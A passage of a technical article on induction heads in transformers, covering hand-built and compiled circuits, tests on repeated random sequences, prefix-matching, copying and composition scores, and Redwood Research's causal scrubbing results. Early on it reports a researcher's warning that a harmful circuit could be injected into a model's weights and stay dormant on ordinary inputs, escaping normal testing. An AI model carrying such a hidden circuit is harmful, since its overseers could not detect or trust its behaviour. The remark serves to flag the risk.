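| Perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) | 14.30 → 14.30 | 9.47 → 9.47 |
| Accuracy on 4,392 other questions | 56.5% → 56.9% | 66.1% → 66.4% |
| GPU memory | 6.83 → 7.89 GiB | 7.94 → 10.65 GiB |
| Time to process 2,048 tokens | 96 → 130 ms | 291 → 434 ms |

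The circuit itself was right on 99.2% of problems in Granite and on all of them in Qwen. Some errors arose after the circuit had produced its answer. When a Granite prompt contained only the sum, the model sometimes added decimals to a correct whole number, and its strict accuracy on those prompts was 87%.

An early version for Granite had a less obvious side effect. Granite's tokenizer groups digits in chunks of up to three, but the circuit wrote one digit at a time. On 60 school maths problems, the model's accuracy fell from 68% to 37%, although the circuit had calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 problems that went wrong. The rest of the model did not process numbers reliably in this form. Writing them in the usual chunks raised accuracy to 70%.

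These are Sah's own measurements, and the comparison with fine-tuning is weak. Fine-tuning on 12,800 examples reached only 42% on Granite and 62% on Qwen, but Qwen scored 74% without it. The fine-tuning therefore made Qwen worse, and a better-tuned run might have done much better. Sah also warns that someone could hide a harmful circuit in the same way. The arithmetic circuit did not fire on any of more than 10,000 inputs outside its task, so ordinary testing would probably miss a dormant harmful circuit.

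*Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025) trains a compiled program into a pretrained model, GPT-2-large. The model learns to solve the program's task, keep its original predictions on ordinary text, and hold the compiled model's variables in its residual stream, where a linear map can read them out. On the paper's three tasks, the model reached 95% to 99.9% accuracy, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning, and its perplexity barely changed. Adding noise to the dimensions that held the variables hurt accuracy much more than adding it to random dimensions, so the model uses those variables.

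The distilled model may not run the program, however. On strings three times as long as those in training, it checked brackets with 98.5% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, but it counted correctly only 2.8% of the time. It also got only 0.9% of four-digit sums right. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model stops representing the program's variables on inputs far from its training data. Distillation needs only a linear map and some training, but the mechanism has to be checked afterwards. Sah's method fixes the mechanism in advance but needs new mathematics for each kind of layer.

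### When to compile

A compiler is useful when an algorithm has too many steps to track by hand, or when someone needs dozens of models with known circuits. For induction, setting the weights by hand is better because the circuit has only two heads, and because comparing it with a trained model requires control over the score gain, the output gain and the number of dimensions. The four-line program is still worth writing as an independent check on the hand-built circuit's predictions.

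Tracr's gain of 100 is only a default, so a builder can also compile first and adjust it afterwards. But the start token scores half as much as a match whatever the gain. With 1,000 positions, the gain must therefore be about 23 to put 99% of the attention in the right place both when there is a match and when there isn't. A builder who sets the two scores separately can reach the same target with a gain of only 16.1 for the match.

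## Testing predictions on repeated sequences

The hand-set weights, the corrected tensor network and the compiled program all implement the same rule, so they should give the same output on any input where the rule gives a definite answer. To test whether a trained model matches them, researchers usually run it on a repeated random sequence, because they can work out beforehand what the circuit has to do at each position.

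### The procedure

1. Draw $T$ tokens at random from the vocabulary, independently and with equal probability.
2. Put the start token first, then the block of $T$ tokens, then an exact copy of the block.
3. Run the model and record the loss at each token and every head's attention weights.
4. Repeat with fresh blocks and average the results.

The start token is at position 0, the first copy fills positions 1 to $T$, and the second copy fills positions $T+1$ to $2T$. The loss at a token, in nats, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token given the earlier tokens. A loss of 0 means the model gave the correct token a probability of 1.

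Random tokens keep the model from using what it knows about language. On ordinary text, as Olsson and colleagues point out, a head could look like an induction head just by attending to earlier tokens that would plausibly come next. In a random block, no token is more plausible than any other. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) instead computed an induction score on 50 passages from TinyStories, a set of simple stories, and that score alone cannot rule out that a head is just attending to plausible next tokens.

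Random tokens also have drawbacks. They look nothing like the training data, and some models tend to perform poorly on uniformly random tokens. For this reason, the Penzai software library's tutorial *Induction Heads in Gemma 2B* (2024) uses random digits instead. Random blocks also contain no words, so they can't reveal heads that copy whole words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes such heads in Llama-2-7b. When the next word is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", an ordinary induction head attends to "window", but these heads attend to "ane".

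### Where the attention should fall

At position $T+i$, the induction head must attend to position $i+1$, just after the earlier occurrence of the current token. It therefore looks back

$$(T+i) - (i+1) = T-1$$

positions. On a plot with queries as rows and keys as columns, this gives a diagonal stripe that begins with the second copy. In the first copy nothing has occurred before, so the attention should rest on the start token.

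*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* found this pattern in its trained two-layer model. With blocks of eight random vectors, the second-layer heads attended seven places back during the second half of the input.

### What the loss should do

The circuit can predict only $T-1$ of the $T$ tokens in the second copy. To predict the first one, it would have to find an earlier occurrence of the preceding token, which is the last token of the block and has not occurred before. For the same reason, the training method in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* keeps the first token of every repeated phrase in the loss when it removes the tokens that induction could predict.

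In the first copy, no model can do better on average than a uniform guess. If a model gives token $v$ the probability $q(v)$ and all $V$ tokens are equally likely, its expected loss is

$$-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v} \ln q(v) \;\ge\; \ln V ,$$

with equality only when $q$ is uniform. For the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the minimum is 10.82 nats. A trained model should be somewhat above it, because it expects language and gives some tokens far too little probability. An average clearly below the minimum points to a mistake, such as a model that can see the token it has to predict.

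The minimum depends on how the tester draws the tokens. A TransformerLens tutorial uses only token numbers from 100 to 19,999, which lowers the minimum to 9.90. With random digits, it is 2.30.

The earlier formulas give exact values for the hand-built circuit. The table uses $T = 50$, GPT-2's vocabulary and the gains chosen for inputs of up to 1,000 tokens ($\beta = 16.1$, a start-token score of 11.5 and $\gamma = 15.4$).

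| Token to predict | Where the head attends | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| any token of the first copy | start token | 10.82 |
| first token of the second copy | start token | 10.82 |
| the other 49 tokens | 49 positions back | about 0.01 |

The 0.01 depends on the gains, so a trained model need not match it, but it should show the same sudden drop at the second token of the copy. An average over the whole copy would obscure this drop and would vary with block length. It is 0.23 here, but the same circuit would average about 2.2 with a block of five tokens.

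A drop in loss alone isn't enough evidence of induction. Suppose a model gives equal probability to each of the 50 tokens it has seen in the context, regardless of their order. Its loss in the second copy is $\ln 50 = 3.9$, far below 10.82. Unlike an induction circuit, this model never reaches a loss below 3.9, and it also improves on the *first* token of the copy.

In a third copy, the circuit can predict all 50 tokens, because the last token of the block has now been followed by the first. Nearly all of the improvement should still come in the second copy. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, measured the loss on each copy, but used the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* instead of random tokens. In most of their models, the loss fell gradually with each further copy. The literal circuit could behave differently from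 these models on such a text, even if they contain induction heads, because a real paragraph repeats many words, which makes a one-token match ambiguous.

### The prefix-matching score

The prefix-matching score measures how much of a head's attention falls where induction requires it. Take a block of three tokens, so that the input is "start A B C A B C". Suppose a head has these attention weights in the second copy, with the targets in bold:

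| Query | 0 start | 1 A | 2 B | 3 C | 4 A | 5 B | 6 C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 A | 0.20 | 0.05 | **0.70** | 0.03 | 0.02 | | |
| 5 B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | **0.80** | 0.02 | 0.01 | |
| 6 C | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | **0.90** | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The score is 0.80, the average of the bold entries. An ideal head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014 when $T = 50$.

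In code, the score is one diagonal of the attention matrix:

```
block  = torch.randint(V, (n, T))
tokens = torch.cat([start, block, block], dim=1)
# A: attention weights [sequence, head, query, key]
score  = A.diagonal(offset=T-1, dim1=-1, dim2=-2)[..., -T:].mean(-1)
```

The slice `-T:` keeps only the queries in the second copy. The TransformerLens tutorial leaves out the start token and averages the whole diagonal, which includes one query from the end of the first copy. That query has nothing to match, so with the tutorial's blocks of 100 tokens, an ideal head scores 100/101.

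Olsson and colleagues use 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, and repeat the block four times after a start token. They average the score over ten such sequences. The averaging method matters with more than two copies, because each token has two earlier occurrences in the third copy and three in the fourth, so an ideal head may divide its attention among them. They describe the score as the average of all the relevant entries. Taken literally, this gives an ideal head only 0.5 on four copies, because its attention adds up to 75 over 150 entries. Adding up the entries in each row and then averaging over the rows gives 1.

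The published definitions do not even agree on which diagonal to use:

| Wording | Distance back | Score of the head above |
|---|---|---|
| tokens *preceded by* a match of the current token | $T-1$ | 0.80 |
| the earlier occurrence itself | $T$ | 0.04 |
| tokens *followed by* the current token | $T+1$ | 0.08 |

Hernandez and colleagues use the first wording, which is correct for induction. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines the score with the second, which describes a head that finds duplicates. The third is in the current version of Olsson and colleagues' paper, which originally had "preceded by" until a correction in September 2022 reversed it. Their next sentence still says that the head attends to the token that induction suggests comes next, so the mistake is almost certainly only in the wording. Anyone comparing scores from different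 papers should check the code or the formula first.

### The copying score

An induction head must also raise the logit of the token it attends to. To test this, Olsson and colleagues use 25 random tokens without repetition. They multiply the head's output by the unembedding to get its direct effect on each logit, subtract the mean, and set negative values to zero so that only increases count. They then divide the increase for the attended token by the increase for all tokens in the sample, and rescale the result to run from −1 to 1.

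For example, suppose a head attends to B and raises the logit of B by 3 and those of two other tokens in the sample by 0.5 each. B gets three quarters of the total increase, which rescales to 0.5. (This treats the ratio as a plain share between 0 and 1. Olsson and colleagues give its range as 0 to 0.5, so their denominator must differ in some way that they do not spell out.)

They also mistakenly left out the start token in this test, and they report that some heads scored unusually low as a result.

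*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses a different copying score, introduced by Elhage and colleagues, which needs no input. The score is the sum of the eigenvalues of the head's OV circuit, taken as a map from tokens to tokens, divided by the sum of their magnitudes. A positive eigenvalue means the head raises the logits of the same combination of tokens that it reads, so a head that only copies has a score of 1. Olsson and colleagues found that the two copying scores correlate well in small attention-only models.

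Neither version checks whether the head copies the correct token at the position where the model has to predict it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) tests this more directly by running GPT-2 small on repeated random tokens and measuring how much each head's output raises the logit of the correct next token.

### Passing one test and failing the other

The prefix-matching score depends on the QK circuit and the copying score on the OV circuit, so a head can score high on one but not the other.

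The TransformerLens tutorial warns of "anti-induction heads", which attend to the right token, so their attention patterns look perfect, but then *lower* that token's logit. A head can also attend correctly but pass on information that only later layers use, so its direct effect on the logits may be small. Conversely, a head can copy whatever it attends to but choose its target by some other rule.

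*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a high prefix-matching score is enough to identify an induction head, because nearly all heads copy to some extent, which makes the copying score worse at telling them apart. This is a reasonable way to make a shortlist, but it can't replace the copying test, because anti-induction heads would also score high on prefix matching.

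*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts a head as an induction head if it is in the top 5% on both scores, and finds 7 among the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The top 5% on each score contains about 51 heads in any model with this many heads, even one with random weights. If the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would pass both thresholds by chance. Percentiles are therefore fine for ranking, but comparing heads with a hand-built circuit requires the scores themselves.

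### A head that seemed to track quotation marks

In 2026, someone trained a small character-level transformer on texts by Nietzsche and searched its 24 heads for one that copies. The highest eigenvalue copying score was 0.615, and the next highest was 0.35. The top-scoring head's OV circuit copied the quotation mark more strongly than any other character. Quotation marks come in pairs, so the head might have been tracking open quotations.

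To check whether the head detected unpaired quotation marks, the experimenter wrote test sentences and looked at where it attended. The head attended to whatever had followed the previous occurrence of the current character, rather than to unpaired quotation marks. When "dog" replaced "cat" in a sentence, the attention moved from the "a" of "cat" to the "o" of "dog". The head was an induction head that could copy other characters as well as quotation marks.

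A second idea, that the head completes brackets, failed in the same way. The head raised the logit of a closing bracket when it attended to an opening one, but it attended to the latest opening bracket whether or not the text had already closed it.

In both cases, the OV circuit suggested what the head copies, but only a controlled change to the input showed when it does so. The evidence for induction is still limited because it comes from a handful of handwritten sentences, and the head missed the induction target in one of them. A repeated random sequence would have been a stronger test, but it also needs its own controls.

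### Changing the distance

A head that always attends 49 positions back, whatever the tokens are, gets a perfect prefix-matching score at $T = 50$ and a very low loss on the copied tokens. It needs only one layer and is easy to build by replacing the previous-token head's one-step shift matrix with a 49-step shift. The standard input can hardly reveal that the head's attention doesn't depend on the tokens, because only one pair of ordinary tokens in the first copy is 49 positions apart.

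Changing the block length $T$ distinguishes an induction head from a head that always looks 49 positions back. At $T = 60$, the induction head looks 59 positions back, while the fixed head copies the wrong token. The tester can also insert $g$ unrelated tokens between the copies, which moves the induction target to $T - 1 + g$ positions back without changing the block.

It is best to avoid very short blocks, because a model can continue them when they repeat without having a clean previous-token head. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* describes a two-layer attention-only model in which one head stores an average of roughly the last four or five tokens. Together with an induction head, that head can continue repeated sequences of two to five tokens.

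### Shuffling the second copy

If the second copy contains the same tokens in a random order, the induction rule still determines where to attend, but most of its predictions are wrong because shuffling preserves only about one neighbouring pair of the block on average. At nearly every other position, the hand-built circuit confidently predicts the token that came next in the first copy, and its loss rises to about 15.3, well above the 10.82 of a uniform guess. The model that predicts only from which tokens have occurred stays at 3.9, since their order doesn't affect its predictions.

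Shuffling also separates several kinds of head by their attention:

| Head | Exact copy, T = 50 | Exact copy, T = 60 | Shuffled copy, T = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-token induction | 49 back | 59 back | token after the earlier occurrence, at varying distances |
| exact two-token induction | 49 back | 59 back | start token, except at surviving pairs |
| fixed distance | 49 back | 49 back | 49 back |
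| duplicate-token | 50 back | 60 back | the earlier occurrence, at varying distances |

For the shuffled copy, the tester has to look up each target from the tokens, since there is no longer a single diagonal to average.

### Forcing repeats inside the block

With a large vocabulary, a one-token head and a two-token head behave almost identically, because a random block hardly ever contains the same token twice. A block of $T$ tokens drawn from a vocabulary of size $V$ has an expected $\binom{T}{2}/V$ matching pairs. For $T = 50$ and $V = 50{,}257$, this is $1225/50{,}257 \approx 0.02$. With a vocabulary of only 64 tokens it is about 19, and the two heads behave differently. The table shows the average attention from positions in the second copy to the position $T-1$ earlier, assuming that gains are large and that the heads attend to the start token when nothing matches.

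| Head | 50,257 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| one token | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| two tokens, exact match only | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The one-token head loses a third of its score because it divides its attention among all earlier successors of the current token. It follows its rule perfectly, so the low score is a result of how the test measures it. The diagonal score will also understate one-token heads in character-level models, because their small vocabularies make tokens repeat often.

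The two-token head misses the first position of the copy because the two most recent tokens there have never occurred together before. Under the soft matching rule of D'Angelo and colleagues, a partial match could still attract attention at that position.

The Penzai tutorial tests Gemma 2B on a repeated block of 20 digits, 01976954310149754605, so the attention target is 19 positions back. In the first copy, the model gives the correct digit a probability of around 5 to 10%, roughly chance level for ten possible digits. After the first four digits of the second copy, this probability rises to about 80 to 100%. The tutorial notes two oddities in the candidate induction heads. Many also attend weakly to earlier digits at three places within the first copy, and most start attending to the target one or two tokens late in the second.

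Matching on two tokens would explain both observations. The block contains exactly three repeated pairs, 01, 97 and 54, and the heads reacted at the three places where these pairs recur. A head that matches on one token should have reacted at twelve places, since twelve of the digits had already appeared. At the second 01, the heads attended to the 9 that had followed the first 01. A one-token head would have attended equally to the 0 that had followed another 1.

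The late start fits too. The second copy begins with a 0 after a 5, and the pair 50 has not occurred before. The next pair, 01, has occurred twice, followed by a different digit each time. The third digit completes 19, the first pair in the second copy with a single earlier match.

The tutorial suggests instead that another circuit may suppress the heads until there is evidence of copying. One block is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the three places are just the ones the tutorial picked from a plot. Testing a block with no repeated digits would distinguish the two explanations, because two-token matching still predicts a one-token delay there, while a circuit that reacts to misleading repeats would not activate.

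Saanum (2025) also found that induction heads are generally sensitive to context. When a token had occurred several times, the heads used the text before it to attend to the right successor. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, heads within a single layer did this in different ways, which is a reason to run the small-vocabulary test on each head separately.

### Input that does not repeat

The last control is a random sequence of $2T$ tokens in which no token occurs twice. An induction head should attend to the start token throughout, and the loss should never drop. This control also distinguishes the fixed-distance head from an induction head, because the fixed-distance head still attends 49 positions back in the second half, even though no token has repeated.

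A few sequences should also repeat a token but follow it with a different one the second time, such as A B C A D, which exposes the index error in Taylor's code. At the second A, the head should attend to B, and the model should wrongly predict B.

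## Comparing the construction with a trained two-layer language model

Tests on repeated sequences show where a head attends and what it copies, but not how it finds the right position. Learning that requires examining the weights or intervening in the model while it runs. In 2021 and 2022, researchers did both with small attention-only models, which have the same parts as the hand-built circuit. The trained circuits resembled the hand-built one less closely under stricter checks.

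### Composition scores

If an induction head builds its keys from what a previous-token head wrote, the weights of the two heads must fit together. Elhage and colleagues measure the fit by multiplying the later head's QK circuit by the earlier head's OV circuit and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the factors:

$$\text{K-composition} = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^2\, W_{OV}^1 \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^2 \rVert\, \lVert W_{OV}^1 \rVert}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \quad W_{OV} = W_O W_V .$$

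The bars denote the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula for Q-composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^2$, and the formula for V-composition uses $W_{OV}^2$ instead of $W_{QK}^2$.

In the one-hot circuit with five tokens, the second QK circuit, $\beta\,\Pi_{\text{tok}}^\top \Pi_{\text{prev}}$, has five entries of $\beta$ and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is $\beta\sqrt5$. The first OV circuit, $\Pi_{\text{prev}}^\top \Pi_{\text{tok}}$, has a norm of $\sqrt5$. Their product is $\beta\,\Pi_{\text{tok}}^\top \Pi_{\text{tok}}$, which has a norm of $\beta\sqrt5$. The K-composition score is therefore $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$, whatever the gain $\beta$. Q- and V-composition are exactly 0 because the induction head's queries and values read only the token block, and the previous-token head never writes there.

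The composition score reaches 1 only when two heads communicate along a single dimension, and it falls as they share more dimensions. Two perfectly connected heads that use 64 dimensions equally score $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$. Two heads with random weights score about $1/\sqrt d$ in a residual stream of $d$ dimensions, which is 0.22 for the 21 dimensions of the one-hot circuit and 0.036 for 768 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues subtract this random level, which leaves the hand-built circuit with about +0.23 for K-composition and −0.22 for both Q- and V-composition.

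"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports a similar pattern in a trained two-layer model. One first-layer head, which attended mostly to the previous token, had strong K-composition with several second-layer induction heads. Most other pairs of heads had composition scores below the random baseline.

A bug had made this picture too clean. One may move a matrix from the front of a product to the back without changing the product's trace or its nonzero eigenvalues, and the software did the same when it computed Frobenius norms. Norms don't allow this. For example,

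$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1\\0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\0&0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\Rightarrow\quad AB = 0, \quad BA = A,$$

so the norm is 0 in one order and 1 in the other. For K-composition, the software could compute the norm of $W_K^2 W_O^1 W_V^1 W_Q^{2\top}$ when it should have computed that of $W_Q^{2\top} W_K^2 W_O^1 W_V^1$.

In the one-hot circuit both norms are $\beta\sqrt5$, so the bug makes no difference there. But if the later head's query read five dimensions of the position block instead of the token block, the correct norm would stay the same and the faulty one would drop to zero. The faulty score therefore favoured pairs of heads in which the later head's query reads the same information that the earlier head copies. Induction needs this match, so the diagram highlighted induction and hid other connections.

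In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The one-hot circuit has no such head.

### Eigenvalues of the QK and OV products

A composition score does not depend on sign. If the hand-built circuit had a gain of $-\beta$ instead of $\beta$, its induction head would attend away from matches, but its K-composition score would still be 0.45. Eigenvalues can distinguish the two circuits.

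Multiplying out the hand-built circuit gives two products that relate tokens to tokens. The OV product, which maps the attended token to the logits, is $\gamma I$. The QK product, which compares the current token with a stored predecessor, is $\beta I$. The eigenvalues of the OV product are all $\gamma$ and those of the QK product are all $\beta$, so the OV product has an eigenvalue copying score of 1, and the same ratio for the QK product is also 1. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues and scores around 0.

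When Elhage and colleagues plotted the heads of their trained model by these two scores, all the induction heads were in the corner where both are highest. They had picked out these heads by their K-composition, which could make the result circular, but they argue that strong composition gave no reason to expect positive eigenvalues in either product. This argument is convincing, so the eigenvalues are the best evidence from the weights alone that these heads match and copy.

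It falls short of proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still fail to copy some tokens. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV product

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -4 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so it has the maximum score of 1. But when the head attends to the first token, it lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 2. Elhage and colleagues mention such cases and describe positive eigenvalues as copying "on average".

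They also checked for V-composition with a method the bug did not affect. They froze the attention weights and ran the model several times, first with every head reading only the embeddings, then with second-layer heads also reading the first layer's output. The difference in loss measures V-composition's contribution, which is zero for the hand-built circuit and was small for the trained model.

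None of these checks measures how much of the model's behaviour the simple circuit accounts for, because two heads can have the right connection and also use several others.

### Giving trained heads ideal attention

One way to measure this is to replace a trained head's attention with the pattern the construction prescribes. Adam Scherlis, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described such a test in a comment Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. In two-layer attention-only models, the Redwood team reliably found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. They replaced one head's attention at a time.

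To judge the result, they also ablated the head, which means removing its contribution, and compared the two changes in loss:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{hypothesis}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}} .$$

A value of 100% means that the model predicts as well with the ideal pattern as with the trained one, and 0% means that it predicts no better with the ideal pattern than without the head.

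| Head | Attention that replaced the trained pattern | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| previous-token | exactly the previous token | 99% |
| induction | start token and exact one-token matches | about 65% |
| induction | the same, plus matches on two tokens | about 75% |

The trained previous-token head is therefore almost identical to one built by hand. The one-token rule for the induction head leaves out about a third of what the head's attention contributes, and matching on two tokens recovers less than a third of the missing part.

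In the trained model, the previous-token head's OV circuit copied tokens into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK circuit mapped them from there back to the usual token embedding. The hand-built circuit does the same with its previous-token block. The trained induction head's OV circuit also copied tokens, but less literally than the construction's, with some fuzzy matching of semantically similar tokens.

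Neither replacement tests the connection between the two heads, though. Once the experimenter sets where the induction head attends, its queries and keys have no effect, so a model that found its matches by pointer arithmetic could score just as well.

### Feeding the heads another text

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from later in 2022, tests the connections themselves. The experimenter first states a hypothesis about which inputs each part of the model uses, then replaces every input that is irrelevant under that hypothesis with one from a different, randomly chosen text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay the same.

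Researchers usually ablate an activation by setting it to zero or to its average. Redwood Research objects that either method may produce a value the model never encounters, so the loss could rise for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Replacing the activation with one from another text keeps its values realistic but removes its information about the right answer.

The model had two attention-only layers with eight heads each. It added position vectors only to the inputs of queries and keys, so it could not use the simple form of pointer arithmetic. The researchers used the attention patterns to identify one previous-token head and two induction heads.

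The researchers wanted to test predictions for which induction is often useful, so they selected tokens by comparing two simple predictors. The first used only how often each token B follows a token A in the corpus. The second started from the same odds, then multiplied the odds of B by a constant for each earlier A in the text that was followed by B, and divided them by that constant for each earlier A that was followed by another token. The researchers selected A if the second predictor did better after it by some margin. They then tested every prediction made right after a selected token in web texts of 300 tokens. These included predictions for which the induction rule gives the wrong answer, so the test also covers what determines when the model uses induction.

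On these predictions, the model's loss was 0.160. Replacing the outputs of both induction heads with their outputs from another text raised the loss to 0.213. The induction heads therefore raise the geometric mean probability of the correct token from about 81% to 85%. The percentages below are shares of the 0.053 difference in loss.

The first hypothesis was the standard account of the circuit. To describe how the researchers tested it, we write $x$ for the embeddings of the real text, $h$ for what the first layer adds on the real text, and $h'$ for what it adds on the other text.

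- **Values come only from the embeddings.** The value input changes from $x + h$ to $x + h'$. This recovered 90%.
- **Queries come only from the embeddings.** The same change to the query input recovered 51%.
- **Keys come only from the previous token, through the previous-token head.** The key input comes entirely from the other text, except that the previous-token head still reads the real token one position back. Even this head's attention weights come from the other text. This recovered 79%.

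All three changes together recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of

$$0.213 - 0.35 \times 0.053 \approx 0.194 .$$

With exact blocks and large gains, the one-hot circuit would score close to 100% on each of these tests, because its matrices read only what the hypothesis allows. The trained model clearly also uses other routes. When the researchers asked some of the induction-heads paper's authors to guess the figure beforehand, their guesses were roughly right.

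### Refining the hypothesis

The researchers then allowed the induction heads more information, a step at a time.

**Average attention in the first layer (62%).** Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way that the induction heads can adapt to. Other heads may attend to the previous token on average and so contribute to the keys. The first refinement includes these effects for all first-layer heads but still takes their attention weights from the other text. The values rose to 97%, so this predictable change accounts for nearly all of their earlier shortfall.

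**Three tokens instead of one (76%).** The queries and keys can now use the current token and the two before it. If "Dursley" appears twice, split into " D", "urs" and "ley", then at the second "urs" both " D" and "urs" match the earlier occurrence. A head that uses both can be more confident than one that uses only "urs". The keys might also restrict induction to certain successors. Three tokens was the smallest window that captured nearly all the gain.

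**Heads that find copies of the current token (91%).** Two first-layer heads, and to some extent a third, often put almost all their attention on occurrences of the current token, wherever they are. At the word "Democratic", for example, one of them attended to every earlier "Democratic". Attention weights from another text miss these positions, so the third refinement lets these heads and the previous-token head run normally on the real text when they contribute to queries and keys. This refinement recovers the most but reveals little about what the heads do.

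**The same heads, as if they attended only to the current token (86%).** In the first layer, the values depend only on the token, because this model never adds positions to them. If a head attends only to copies of the current token, its output is

$$\sum_k A(q,k)\, W_O W_V\, x_k = W_O W_V\, x_q \sum_k A(q,k) = W_O W_V\, x_q ,$$

whichever copies it attends to. The fourth refinement replaces each of the three heads with this simple output in the queries, and takes the difference from the head's real output from the other text. The queries still recovered 97%, so in effect these heads just transform the current token. The keys went back to their treatment in the second refinement, which is why the total is lower than 91%.

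**Exceptions in the previous-token head (89%).** This head does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe into two tokens, it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". It also behaves unusually after "a" or "an" and at "to" or a full stop. In a further experiment, the researchers used a few such rules to sort positions into typical and atypical ones, and took attention weights only from positions of the same type. This raised the figure for the keys from 91% to 94%.

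The table gives all the results. The last column multiplies the separate figures for queries, keys and values.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 0.194 | 36% |
| average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 0.180 | 63% |
| three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 0.173 | 77% |
| copy-finding heads run normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 0.165 | 92% |
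| copy-finding heads simplified | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 0.167 | 86% |
| previous-token exceptions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 0.166 | 88% |

The product is always within two points of the measured total, so each wrong claim seems to remove a fixed share of the benefit left by the other two. The queries are therefore the weakest part of the standard account. Even if its claims about keys and values had been perfect, it would have recovered only about half of the loss.

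### Why 65% and 35% are compatible

The two low figures for the one-token rule come from different interventions. In the first test, the experimenter sets where the induction head attends. In the second, the trained matrices determine the position, with part of their usual input replaced by information about other words. Causal scrubbing also tests values and keys at the same time, uses selected tokens, and ablates two induction heads for its baseline, whereas Scherlis's team ablated only the head they were testing.

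The hand-built circuit shows how much the intervention matters. Give its first layer an extra head that attends to the current token and copies it, and let the induction head's query use the original and the copy equally. A match now scores 5 from each, or 10 in total. With 300 visible positions and one match, the match gets

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 299} \approx 98.7\%$$

of the attention. If the copy comes from another text, a match normally scores only 5, and its share falls to 33%. This circuit follows the one-token rule perfectly and would pass a test with ideal attention. It fails the query test because half of its signal arrives by a route that the hypothesis doesn't mention. The 51% for queries therefore doesn't mean that the induction rule is half wrong.

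A similar explanation reconciles the exceptions in the previous-token head with the 99% for exact previous-token attention. Attention weights borrowed from the other text can put an exception where the real text needs ordinary previous-token attention, which makes the key there wrong. An exact pattern never has this problem. Replacing the exceptions with the regular pattern may do very little damage, even though misplaced ones are harmful.

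### What the trained circuit has that the construction lacks

Some of these differences are only in the wiring. For example, the heads that transform the current token give the induction head a second route to information it already has. A builder could add such a head and lower the gain to compensate without changing the circuit's predictions.

Matching on three tokens changes the predictions when a token has had several successors. In the corrected diagram of Elhage and colleagues, an additional head attends to the last several tokens, and its most likely role is this kind of matching. The construction with several copying heads in the first layer, one for each distance, is therefore a better starting point for modelling trained heads than the one-token circuit.

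The trained previous-token head depends on the text as well as position, while the hand-built one depends only on position. In "I've", the hand-built one-hot circuit would store the token for half of the apostrophe as the predecessor of "ve", while the trained head stores mostly "I".

Almost none of this shows up on a repeated random sequence, where matching on more than one token makes little difference and an apostrophe or "to" rarely appears. The one-token circuit could therefore predict a trained model's attention on these sequences almost perfectly and still recover only 35% of the loss on ordinary text.

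Even the refined account is incomplete. The researchers think the two induction heads probably do other things too, and call them induction heads partly for convenience.

### What "loss recovered" measures

Loss recovered can be negative or exceed 100%, and it depends heavily on the baseline. The standard account recovered 35%, but it would have recovered 99.7% if the baseline were a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens, which has a loss of 10.82. On that scale, the model without working induction heads would already have recovered 99.5%. The stricter baseline is right for a claim about induction heads, and figures that use different baselines are not comparable.

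Redwood Research also tested a small model that checks whether brackets balance, using shuffled correct answers as the baseline. Their most detailed hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss. However, its loss was 1.22, while always predicting the overall proportion of balanced sequences, 26%, gives a loss of 0.573. With this constant prediction as the baseline, the hypothesis recovers −113%. It may still capture something real, because a model that assigns high probability to wrong answers on a few inputs can have a very high loss.

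Averaging also hides errors that cancel out. Suppose the original model has losses of 0.1 and 0.3 on two predictions, and the altered model has 0.3 and 0.1. The average is the same, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though the altered model's loss differs from the original's on both predictions. A comment on the post *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* suggests averaging the absolute difference in loss on each prediction instead.

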